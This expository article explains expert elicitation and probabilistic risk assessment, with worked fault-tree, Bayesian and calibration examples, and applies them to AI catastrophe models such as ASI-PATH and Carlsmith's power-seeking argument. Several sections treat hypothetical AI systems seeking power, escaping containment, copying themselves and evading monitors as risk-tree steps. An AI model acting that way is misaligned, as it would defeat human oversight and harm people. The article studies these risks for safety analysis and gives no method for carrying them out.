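# Structured expert elicitation for modeling pathways to AI catastrophe

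## Expert estimates, scenario trees and missing data

In structured expert elicitation, an analyst chooses experts, asks them for probabilities and combines their answers under a documented procedure, usually because there are too few recorded failures to estimate the probabilities from data. Safety engineers often put the answers into a scenario tree, a diagram that breaks an accident into steps or conditions, each with its own probability. Listing the scenarios, giving each step a probability and combining them is called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which nuclear regulators and space agencies have long used. A small group of researchers now wants to do the same for catastrophes that advanced AI might cause, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or people losing control of an AI system.

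### Probability without a track record

An accident that has never happened has no long-run frequency, but it can still be assigned a probability if probability means a degree of belief. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) distinguishes the two terms, defining frequency as the measurable result of repeated trials and probability as a degree of belief. To give degrees of belief a common scale, the paper uses an imaginary basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Assigning a probability of 0.632 to any event, whether in a horse race or a reactor, means being as confident in it as in drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower while blindfolded. On this view, a shortage of data is a reason to use probability rather than avoid it. Stating a number is therefore legitimate, though that does not make the estimate a good one.

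Experts who are unsure of a quantity can give a range, usually as percentiles. Suppose an engineer is asked how many hours a pump will run before it breaks, and answers 200, 1,000 and 6,000 for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that the pump breaks before 200 hours, a 50% chance that it breaks before 1,000, and a 5% chance that it lasts beyond 6,000, which leaves a 90% chance that it breaks between 200 and 6,000 hours.

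Calibration is the match between an expert's stated probabilities and what turns out to be true. Over many questions, about 90% of true values should fall between a well-calibrated expert's 5th and 95th percentiles. An expert whose ranges contain only half of them is overconfident. A single answer is little evidence of calibration, but a hundred can be informative. Cooke's classical model, a widely used elicitation method, weights experts partly by their calibration on questions whose answers the analyst already knows.

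Kaplan and Garrick define risk with three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each scenario *s* has a likelihood *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of triplets (*s*, *p*, *x*). They disliked the common shortcut of multiplying probability by consequence. The certain loss of one life and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a thousand lives have the same product, but hardly anyone would treat them as the same risk.

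They also noticed that whenever an analyst presents a risk figure, someone asks how confident the analyst is in it. They therefore put a probability distribution on the frequency itself, so an analyst can be 90% confident that an accident of a given size happens no more often than once in so many years. Scenario trees can include percentile ranges in the same way, by giving a step a whole distribution instead of a single number.

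### A fault tree and an event tree

A fault tree starts from the final failure and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Guide to Reliability Analysis* for reusable launch vehicles includes a small example, in which the final failure is that a thruster still receives propellant after cutoff. Two isolation valves should prevent this, so it happens only if both stay open.

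```
Thruster gets propellant after cutoff             0.016
└─ AND
   ├─ Valve 1 stays open                          0.125
   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ Operator fails to close it            0.05
   │     └─ Valve itself fails to close           0.079
   │        └─ OR
   │           ├─ Contamination                   0.03
   │           └─ Mechanical failure              0.05
   └─ Valve 2 stays open (same branches)          0.125
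```

The event at an OR gate occurs if any one of the events below it occurs. For two independent events, its probability is *p*₁ + *p*₂ − *p*₁*p*₂, where the subtraction avoids double-counting cases in which both occur. Contamination and mechanical failure give 0.03 + 0.05 − 0.0015, or about 0.079. Combining this with the operator's 0.05 in the same way gives about 0.125. The event at an AND gate occurs only if every event below it occurs. If those events are independent, their probabilities multiply, so two events with probability 0.125 give 0.125 × 0.125, or about 0.016.

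An event tree runs the other way. It starts from a first event and branches forward to the possible outcomes. The FAA's example is a fire in the propellant feed system of a reusable launch vehicle:

```
Fire starts
├─ Detected (0.90)
│  ├─ Put out (0.95)       no damage           0.855
│  └─ Not put out (0.05)   extensive damage    0.045
└─ Not detected (0.10)     extensive damage    0.100
```

Multiplying the probabilities along each path, then adding the results for the paths that end badly, gives a 0.145 probability of a bad outcome. The two kinds of tree can be used together, since an engineer can use a fault tree of the detection system to work out the 0.10 probability of a missed fire.

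Multiplying the probabilities at the AND gate is valid only if the two valves fail independently, and often they don't. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training* uses almost the same case to explain common cause failure: two valves of similar design and manufacture, working in the same environment, are more likely to fail together than their separate failure rates suggest. If the contamination comes from a shared tank and always jams both valves or neither, the probability of the top event rises from 0.016 to about 0.039, even though the basic probabilities are unchanged.

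### The Reactor Safety Study

This approach took more than twenty years to gain acceptance. Bartel's *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (2016), a history for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how a statistician at the Hanford plutonium reactors proposed in 1953 treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and estimating each link. Eight months later General Electric, which ran the site, concluded that it couldn't get realistic numbers. Its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and neither its statisticians nor its engineers understood both the reactors and the statistics. In the mid-1960s a contractor put the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. The Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, did not believe figures that low and blamed the error on common-cause failures, in which one event disables several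 components.

Fault trees came out of American missile and aerospace work. According to *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), an early calculation for Apollo gave an unacceptably low chance of success, and NASA did little more of this kind of analysis until it lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986. Nuclear regulators went ahead, and in 1972 they recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, his plan relied on faster computers, fault trees and a growing body of operating data. More than fifty people worked on the Reactor Safety Study for over three years, and the NRC published it in October 1975.

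A review panel led by the physicist Hal Lewis endorsed the study's methods in 1978 but found that it had understated its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the executive summary. Two months later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with a small loss of coolant, a kind of event the study had rated as more important than engineers had thought. Opinion of PRA then improved, and by 1995 it was NRC policy to extend its use to all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed.

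### Three ways for data to be missing

Rasmussen's team could at least draw on the record of operating plants. Without such a record, an analyst's options depend on which data are missing.

**A known step may have no failure record.** For example, engineers may agree that a valve on the diagram could stick, though no one has seen that model of valve do so. This is the mildest case of missing data because they can test the valve, look up similar valves or ask someone who has worked with them.

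**A system may never have operated as a whole.** A new rocket may contain parts with long histories, but before its first flight nobody has seen them work together or knows how many mistakes this manufacturer makes. Engineers then look for an analog, an existing system similar enough that its failure record counts as evidence about the new one. The FAA's guide illustrates this with invented figures. An inexperienced developer plans a vehicle that will fly much as the X-15 rocket plane did, and experience with experimental planes suggests a failure probability of 0.05 per flight. Inexperienced developers fail three to four times as often as experienced ones, so the estimate is raised to 0.20. The analog's record, supplemented by expert opinion, also gives the share of failures in each phase: 48% in powered flight, 40% in reentry, 11% in the glide to landing and 1% in the drop from the carrier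 aircraft. The estimated probability of a failure in powered flight is therefore 48% of 0.20, or 0.096.

An analog supplies a starting rate and a rough division of that rate among the steps. Whether the analog really resembles the system being modeled remains a judgment, and all the later calculations depend on it. Pre-flight estimates for spacecraft rely heavily on analogs.

**A scenario tree may omit a step because nobody has thought of it, and experts can't estimate the probability of a missing branch.** The Reactor Safety Study had no sequence in which operators misread a meter and turned off pumps they needed, as they did at Three Mile Island. Critics of the study had already questioned why anyone should trust a finite analysis when the list of possible scenarios is endless. Kaplan and Garrick accepted that point and proposed adding a category called "other", with its own probability,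 for every scenario not on the list. They admitted that this looks like a logical trick, but argued that it turns the objection into a question about evidence. They added that some evidence is always available, because nothing in the "other" category has happened yet, or it would be on the list.

### Prior and posterior

Analysts can use Bayes' rule to work out how much the absence of a failure so far should change their estimate of the failure rate. They start from a prior, the probability distribution they hold before seeing new data. For each possible failure rate, they multiply its prior probability by the probability of the observed data if that rate were true, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. The resulting distribution is the posterior.

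For events that either happen or don't, a beta distribution can spread belief over all failure probabilities between 0 and 1. Its shape depends on two numbers, *a* and *b*, which act like counts of failures and successes and give an average failure probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each new failure adds 1 to *a*, and each new success adds 1 to *b*.

For the new launch vehicle, with its borrowed failure probability of 0.20, an analyst might treat the analog evidence as worth five flights, one of them a failure. The prior is then Beta(1, 4), which has a mean of 0.20 and 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of about 0.01, 0.16 and 0.53. If the vehicle then flies five times without failing, the posterior is Beta(1, 9). The mean drops to 0.10 and the 95th percentile to about 0.28.

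Another analyst might trust the analog more and count it as fifty flights with ten failures. That prior, Beta(10, 40), has the same average of 0.20, but the average falls only to 0.18 after the same five good flights. When real trials are few, the weight an analyst gives the prior affects the estimate about as much as the results of the trials do.

Barrett and Baum (2017), in *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process*, suggest using expert judgment about AI as a prior and updating it when observations arrive. A flat prior, Beta(1, 1), is the usual way to express ignorance, but they warn that the result then depends on how the analyst happened to divide up the model.

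The same calculation shows the limits of the "other" category. Starting from a flat prior, 98 uneventful years lower the mean estimate of the yearly probability of an unlisted accident to 1 in 100. A system that has never run has no uneventful years to count, so the posterior is the same as the prior. The problem partly remains for systems with a history. BSEE's *PRA Procedures Guide* (2017), written for the US regulator of offshore drilling, states that severe accidents are too rare to calibrate the models from experience, and that in general nobody can prove a complex system's risk is below a given threshold.

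### What structure adds to asking for opinions

If so much depends on the prior, how the analyst obtains it matters a great deal. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) faces the same problem when it assesses risks from contaminated food and animal feed. Its *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) starts from the psychological finding that unaided experts often give biased estimates of the quantities that risk models need, and particularly of the uncertainty around those quantities.

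Most of the remedies are procedural. The first is to decide who counts as an expert. *Cooke's procedure for expert judgement* has a committee choose experts using criteria that include experimental experience, publications, variety of background and balance of views. This is difficult for AI because, as Barrett and Baum point out, people who know AI may not be good at technological forecasting, and good forecasters may not know much about AI. They would therefore have AI experts draw the model and forecasters help with the numbers.

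The experts then practise stating their beliefs as percentiles, which few people do naturally. Before the real session, two experienced people check the questions for ambiguity. Each expert may interpret "Is this valve reliable?" differently, so it is better to ask "In the next 1,000 commands to close, how many times will this valve stay open?", which has an answer that someone could eventually check.

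Structured elicitation records experts' reasons along with their numbers, partly so that experts can learn from each other and outsiders can see what an estimate is based on. In the procedure that Food Standards Australia New Zealand (2024) describes, experts make a first estimate, discuss it and then revise it in private if they wish, without having to tell anyone whether they did.

Finally, the analyst combines the answers using a stated rule, usually a weighted average. If one expert gives a step a probability of 0.02 and another gives it 0.20, equal weights produce 0.11. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in favour of the first expert produce 0.056, about half as much, so an analyst who picks the weights after seeing the answers can steer the result. Barrett and Baum caution that experts may differ because they start from different basic assumptions, in which case averaging hides that disagreement,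 the most useful thing the analyst has learned.

People developed these methods for machines they had designed part by part. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) notes that developers "grow" current AI models by fitting them to data, with no complete blueprint of how they work and little history to consult. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) draws inspiration from the Reactor Safety Study but argues that classical PRA fits AI poorly because it assumes that analysts can name most failure modes in advance. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" risk modeling, but the paper finds no agreement on what that is.

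The Atomic Energy Commission consulted experts for a 1957 report on reactor accidents, and some refused to give any probability because they thought a number would encourage people to believe that the probability could be known. Reactors had only a short operating record then. An AI system capable of causing a catastrophe has no comparable predecessor, and it may involve all three kinds of missing data. It is unclear which of these methods, if any, work for advanced AI.

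## Drawing pathways to AI catastrophe as a tree

Before experts can estimate probabilities, someone has to choose the tree's final event, list the steps that lead to it, and decide which gates are AND and which are OR. Researchers dispute all of these choices for AI, and changing a single gate can affect the result more than changing any of the probabilities.

### ASI-PATH, a fault tree without numbers

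Barrett and Baum (2017) drew an early fault tree, ASI-PATH, in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. The tree's top event is a major global catastrophe. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI much more intelligent than humans in all respects. The model covers one path, in which people build a "seed" AI that can improve its own software or hardware, successive versions become smarter (the "takeoff"), and the resulting AI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world.

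```
ASI catastrophe
└─ AND
   ├─ A seed AI takes off and gains decisive advantage
   │  └─ AND
   │     ├─ Superintelligence from takeoff is possible
   │     ├─ Humans create a seed AI
   │     └─ Containment fails
   └─ The superintelligence acts unsafely
      └─ AND
         ├─ Human attempts to make its goals safe fail
         ├─ The AI does not make its own goals safe
         └─ Nothing deters it from acting unsafely
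```

Every gate in these top layers is an AND, so this kind of catastrophe needs all six conditions, and blocking any one prevents it. OR gates appear lower down, for example where a seed AI could be a new design, an emulation of a whole human brain or something else. Many groups of nodes include a catch-all "other" node like the one Kaplan and Garrick proposed, which is useful because people tend not to notice a missing branch. Barrett and Baum also add boxes for interventions, such as review boards for risky research, with arrows to the events that each might make less likely.

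Barrett and Baum were least sure about how to make an AI's goals safe. Designers might build in four kinds of measure before takeoff: safe goals, goals that stay stable as the system rewrites itself, openness to correction during takeoff, and anything else that helps. It was unclear whether safety required all four or just one, so Barrett and Baum labeled the gate "AND/OR?". Assume each measure independently has a 50% chance of failing. If one working measure is enough, safety is lost only when all four fail, which has a probability of about 0.06. If all four are required, safety is lost when any of them fails, which has a probability of about 0.94. Better estimates of the 50% would do little to reduce this difference. Barrett and Baum suggest assigning a probability to each version of the gate, as an analyst would for an uncertain number.

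Gates are easy to get wrong. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail *or* if people fail to contain the resulting superintelligence. They then restate this as a seed AI taking off *and* nobody containing the result. If the two events are independent and each has a probability of 0.5, the probability that containment fails is 0.75 with *or* and 0.25 with *and*. *And* makes more sense, because a superintelligence has to exist before it can escape.

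They left out the numbers because many of the parameters were highly uncertain, and estimating them rigorously would have taken far more research than one paper allowed. They wanted someone to make these estimates eventually, and thought the uncertainty was a reason to do it carefully, not to give up.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021) did give numbers. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, concerns AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand what they could gain by having power over people. He argues in six steps and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier steps are true.

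| By 2070 | Probability given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
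| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In April 2021 Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The note he added to the report gives only the new total, so it doesn't show which premises he had changed his mind about.

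The argument is a single path through an event tree. At each fork, one branch continues towards catastrophe and the other leaves the path. The multiplication doesn't assume that the steps are independent, because each probability is conditional on the steps before it:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This rule is exact. The last term is the hard one to estimate, because experts have to imagine a world in which A and B have already happened.

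Readers can also replace any number they disagree with. Someone who is certain that these systems will be feasible by 2070 can change the first 65% to 100%, which raises the total to about 7.9%. Carlsmith encouraged this and described his own figures as unstable. Using low and high values for the premises, he got totals from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

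Carlsmith's tree has a different top event from Barrett and Baum's ASI-PATH. ASI-PATH assumes, for the sake of analysis, that humanity losing control of its future is not in itself a catastrophe. Carlsmith's sixth premise gives a 95% probability that such a loss is a catastrophe, at least when it is permanent and unintended. Totals from the two trees would therefore be probabilities of different events.

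A step can also suit some scenarios better than others. Participants in a later workshop on Carlsmith's argument thought $1 trillion of damage was an unnatural intermediate step for several kinds of takeover. An AI system might gain power quietly through manipulation and economic pressure, or entirely legally. An expert who has such a scenario in mind could give premise 4 a low probability while still expecting the kind of takeover the tree is meant to include.

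### MTAIR and disagreement among experts

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) maps the main disputes about AI risk, building on a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The map covers how high-level machine intelligence might arrive, how quickly its abilities might then grow, whether training could produce systems with goals of their own, how much safety research might help, and how people might lose control. Arrows show which answers affect others. For example, whether advanced AI will behave like an agent affects whether it is likely to modify itself, which in turn affects how fast it might improve. The team began building the map in software so that users could enter probabilities and see how they change the result.

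Team members later put Carlsmith's six premises into the same software, together with estimates that Open Philanthropy had collected from reviewers of his report. The estimates differed so widely that the team added a second layer of uncertainty to the ordinary probability for each premise, such as 40% for premise 3. This second layer is a distribution over what that probability might be, fitted to the spread of the reviewers' answers. Reviewers left a few entries blank because they were reluctant to accept the way Carlsmith had divided up the problem, and a wider distribution can't represent that kind of disagreement.

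The second layer lowered the median probability of catastrophe from 5% to about 0.75% as the team widened the distributions around Carlsmith's own numbers. The mean hardly changed. Multiplying several uncertain numbers produces many small results and a few large ones, which pulls the median down but not the mean.

The mean is the right figure for a decision. If a coin lands heads either 10% or 50% of the time, and both are equally likely, the chance of heads on the next toss is 30%, the mean of the two. The effect on the median also reverses if the tree lists the things that must go right for humanity to survive, since more uncertainty then lowers the median chance of survival.

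The team acknowledged that the model treats uncertainty about each premise as independent. This implausibly implies that a reviewer who is pessimistic about premise 3 is no more likely than anyone else to be pessimistic about premise 5.

### Fault tree, event tree or Bayesian network

A fault tree works best when the bad outcome is clear but its causes are not. It also lets the analyst find the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that would cause the outcome. An event tree is better when the starting event is known and safeguards act in a definite order. It can also represent timing. In their companion chapter, Barrett and Baum draw an event tree with a branch for each year from 2015 to 2100 in which a breakthrough towards superintelligence might occur.

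A Bayesian network is useful when one factor affects several steps, or when new evidence about one step should change the estimates for others. Each node is a variable, with arrows pointing to it from the variables that directly influence it. A table gives the node's probabilities for every combination of those variables' values, so a yes/no node with five yes/no influences needs 32 probabilities. Jackson and colleagues point out that results from capability tests or real incidents can update such a network, but that large networks are hard to compute and experts struggle to give well-calibrated numbers for them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses Bayesian networks for AI-assisted cyberattacks.

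None of these diagrams handles feedback well, because their arrows never lead back to an earlier node. Suppose a company cuts its safety testing because a rival is catching up. Its early release makes the rival hurry, so the company cuts testing further. Testing is both a cause and an effect of the race, so it has no single place in the tree. Modelers can get around this by copying each variable for every time period, so that this year's race affects next year's testing. Ten variables over ten years then become a hundred nodes, and experts have to estimate how each year affects the next. Carlsmith thought attempts to correct misbehaving AI systems were hard to analyze in detail because they involve too many actors and feedback loops.

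In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) draws flowcharts for sudden and gradual loss of control. He considers traditional methods suitable for risks that develop along a straight path, such as AI-assisted biological attacks. For risks with feedback and cascading effects, he suggests methods such as systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). An analyst using STPA examines how people, organizations and machines control one another, and how that control could break down even if every part works as designed. A fault tree can easily miss such breakdowns because no component has failed.

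*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies this approach to AI. Its case studies concern control systems in which AI was one component, which is quite different from a general-purpose AI escaping human control. STPA can help find missing branches, but it can't replace the tree's probability calculations because it doesn't produce a probability.

Some newer work on loss of control breaks the problem into parts without building a probability tree. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) divides the risk into a misaligned motive, the capability to cause harm and the ability to evade monitoring, then divides these into 13 aspects that researchers can measure. The three parts resemble the inputs to an AND gate, but a model's score for evading monitors in a test is not the probability that it will evade them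 after release, so a further estimate has to connect the two.

### Steps that fail together

The steps in an AI tree can have a common cause, just as valves can fail together because they share a contaminated tank. A model that is better at planning, for example, is often better at programming and persuasion too. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that a single benchmark score may reflect several capabilities.

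A small Bayesian network with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the next generation of AI brings a large jump in general capability. A catastrophe requires a system to copy itself outside its developer's control and to hide from monitors. Each step has a probability of 0.8 if the jump happens and 0.1 if it doesn't, and the two steps are independent once we know whether it happened.

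The overall probability of each step is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.31. The probability of both steps is 0.3 × 0.8² + 0.7 × 0.1², or about 0.20. An analyst who treated the steps as independent would multiply 0.31 by 0.31 and get about 0.10. If a system is seen copying itself, the probability that it can hide from monitors rises from 0.31 to about 0.64, because the copying suggests that the jump has happened.

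The error grows with the number of steps. With ten such steps, the correct probability is about 3%, but multiplying ten copies of 0.31 gives about 8 in a million, even though every individual estimate is right in both calculations.

Dependence has the opposite effect at an OR gate. If either step alone were enough for a catastrophe, the probability would be about 0.52 under independence but about 0.42 with the shared cause, because the two steps would often occur together. Assuming independence can therefore make the estimated risk too low or too high, depending on the gate.

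Estimating the dependence directly takes many more numbers. Ten parameters have 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairwise correlations, and experts may find these harder to judge than the parameters themselves. An expert's estimates can also contradict each other. If A has a correlation of 0.9 with both B and C, then B and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62 with each other, but an expert who considers one pair at a time could easily say 0.3.

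Even a consistent set of 45 correlations doesn't determine how often all ten things happen together. One option is a copula, a function that combines separate distributions into a joint one. Touzet and colleagues include copulas among the tools for AI risk but note that choosing the right copula can be difficult.

It is often easier to ask about the common cause. A full description of ten yes/no events needs 1,023 independent numbers. If one yes/no cause accounts for all the dependence between them, 21 are enough: the probability of the cause and two probabilities for each event, one with the cause and one without it. That is a strong assumption, but experts can more easily discuss whether a general jump in capability is the right cause than whether a correlation is 0.4 or 0.6.

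Murray and colleagues describe a related problem with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. High confidence in the conclusion requires very high confidence in every supporting claim, and simple ways of combining the claims often assume independence. If an argument needs ten independent claims and each is 95% likely, the chance that all are true is about 60%. It could be as high as 95% if the claims are either all true or all false.

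Safeguards against a capable AI system may be even more likely than valves to fail together. Carlsmith points out that a power-seeking AI, unlike nuclear contamination, would be trying to defeat the people containing it. Two safeguards that fail independently under random faults might both fail against an AI that is looking for ways around them.

### Whether to multiply or average first

Dependence also affects how analysts should combine experts' estimates. Suppose a catastrophe has two steps. Expert A gives each step a probability of 0.9, and expert B gives each 0.1. Both experts estimate the second step assuming the first has happened.

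| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Expert B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Multiply, then average | | | 0.41 |
| Average, then multiply | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If the analyst trusts the experts equally, the answer should be 0.41. The first step happening would be evidence that A understands the situation better, because A expected it and B did not. By Bayes' rule, the weight on A should then rise from 0.5 to 0.9, which makes the probability of the second step given the first 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. Multiplying that by the first step's probability of 0.5 gives 0.41. Averaging the experts' probabilities at each step before multiplying ignores this evidence and leaves the second step at 0.5.

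Averaging first can also give the higher figure. If A answers 0.9 and then 0.1, and B answers 0.1 and then 0.9, each expert's product is 0.09. The average for each step is still 0.5, so averaging first gives 0.25 again, even though both experts' answers imply 0.09.

Sometimes no expert can estimate every step in the chain. A biologist might estimate one step and a security specialist another, so there are no individual products to average. It is then reasonable to combine the estimates for each step before multiplying the steps together, provided that the specialists assume the same scenario and condition on the same earlier events.

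In a simulation, this choice can be hard to see. If the program picks one expert at random for each run and uses all of that expert's answers, the average result is 0.41. If it picks an expert afresh for each step, the result is 0.25. MTAIR's version of Carlsmith's argument has the same problem as the second method, because it samples the premises separately. Whichever method analysts use, they should also publish the two experts' individual results, 0.81 and 0.01, since neither expert believes 0.41.

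### Do long chains make catastrophe look too unlikely?

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave each a 50% chance, which made Trump's chance of winning the nomination about 2%. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, criticized this reasoning in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* after Trump had passed the first four stages. Under Silver's estimates, Trump then had a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

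Yudkowsky identifies three errors. People fail to condition later steps on earlier ones, and even those who try rarely imagine how much four surprising victories would change their minds. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, so adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* criticizes Silver more narrowly. It says his low initial estimate may have been reasonable, but he was probably wrong to imply that, after passing four stages, Trump would still have at best an even chance at each of the others.

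To illustrate the third error, suppose a step has a probability of 0.5 and an analyst splits it into three parts. Each part must then average about 0.79 for their product to remain 0.5. An expert who cautiously gives each part 0.6 ends up with 0.22 for the whole step.

When Carlsmith posted his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* online, one commenter objected that his 5% estimate meant being 95% confident that no such catastrophe would happen by 2070. The commenter thought this was far too confident and suspected the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith accepted that his method could cause bias, but argued that a single overall forecast can hide how many things have to happen, and that some outcomes do have many requirements.

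As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises. The new probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20% again gave about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because he had deliberately kept his answers consistent and was already used to thinking in six steps. A better test would be to have different people estimate the six-step version, the three-step version and the overall probability.

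Carlsmith also agreed that his total was a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He doubted that the main scenarios of this kind made up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, the total would be about 10%, so these scenarios could matter as much as any of his premises.

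Others objected to calling this a fallacy. Yudkowsky had singled out Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman answered in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post doubted that anyone could condition properly across about 30 steps. If the early stages of cryonics went surprisingly well, the likely explanation would be that it had become a large and successful industry, which would make many of the later failures less likely.

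Another commenter, who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used this kind of breakdown all the time. A forecaster replying to Carlsmith's draft said that such breakdowns help correct a tendency to overestimate dramatic events, though the longest chain they could remember using had four steps. These are only recollections, but they support keeping the method and using short chains with carefully conditioned estimates.

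Some critics object to treating catastrophe as the outcome that needs explaining. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that Carlsmith's breakdown may lower estimates because it asks how humanity might avoid catastrophe, rather than how it might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If reaching such a state takes six achievements, each with an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of success is only 26%. The framing would make no difference if people's probabilities were fully consistent, but people who give comfortable middling answers can get a low risk from one framing and a high risk from the other.

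Lists of alternative routes can mislead in the same way. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how small overestimates add up when any one of many events would be enough. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a total of 65%, but if the true chance of each is 3%, the total is 26%. The routes may also overlap. If all ten depend entirely on the same event, which has a 10% chance, the total is 10%. Adding an omitted OR branch can therefore correct an estimate that was too low, but only if the branch is a separate route and its probability is more than a minimum given out of politeness.

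## Scoring and weighting experts by questions with known answers

A scenario tree with agreed branches still needs numbers, and experts often give very different ones. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model to decide how much weight to give each expert's answers. He mixes the questions of interest with calibration questions, whose true values the analyst already knows or will soon learn. In Nane and Hanea's interview with him, *Building on Foundations*, Cooke traces the first applications to ESTEC, the European Space Agency's technical center, and credits nuclear safety work in the 1990s with standardizing the method.

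The procedure has five steps:

1. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every calibration question and every question of interest.
2. The analyst counts where the true answers to the calibration questions fall among the expert's percentiles, and turns the counts into a calibration score.
3. The analyst measures how narrow the expert's ranges are, which gives an information score.
4. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. The analyst rescales the weights so that they add up to one.
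5. For each question of interest, the analyst takes the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

### The calibration score

Three percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals. If an expert's percentiles are right, the true value's chances of falling in each interval, from lowest to highest, form the list *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). With *N* calibration questions, the analyst counts the true values in each interval and divides by *N* to get the observed shares, *s*. The distance between the two lists is the relative information:

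I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

This is zero when the shares match *p* exactly and grows as they move apart. An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. The calibration score is then

C = 1 − F(2N · I(s, p))

where F is the cumulative chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom (three because the fourth share follows from the others). C is a p-value. It is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, through bad luck, do at least this badly.

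Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, give a simpler version that only checks whether true values fall inside the 90% ranges. A well-calibrated expert who answers ten questions should expect one miss. The probability of three or more misses is 0.07, of four or more 0.01, and of five or more 0.002. The full score also checks whether the medians are too high or too low, as these results for 20 questions illustrate:

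| True values in the four intervals | What the counts suggest | I(s, p) | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | Perfect match | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | Ranges slightly too narrow | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | Ranges too narrow | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | Ranges far too narrow | 0.51 | 0.0001 |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | Ranges too wide | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| 1, 3, 15, 1 | Medians too low | 0.22 | 0.03 |

For counts of 5, 5, 5, 5, every share is 0.25. Each outer interval adds 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.05), or 0.402, and each inner interval adds 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.45), or −0.147. The sum is 0.51, and multiplying by 2 × 20 gives 20.4. A chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 20.4 about once in 7,000 draws.

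The score depends on the number of questions as well as the share of true values in each interval. An expert with 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of true values in the four intervals scores 0.10 on ten questions but 0.006 on twenty, because the same shares over more questions are stronger evidence of poor calibration. To compare experts from two studies, analysts use the smaller *N* in the formula for both.

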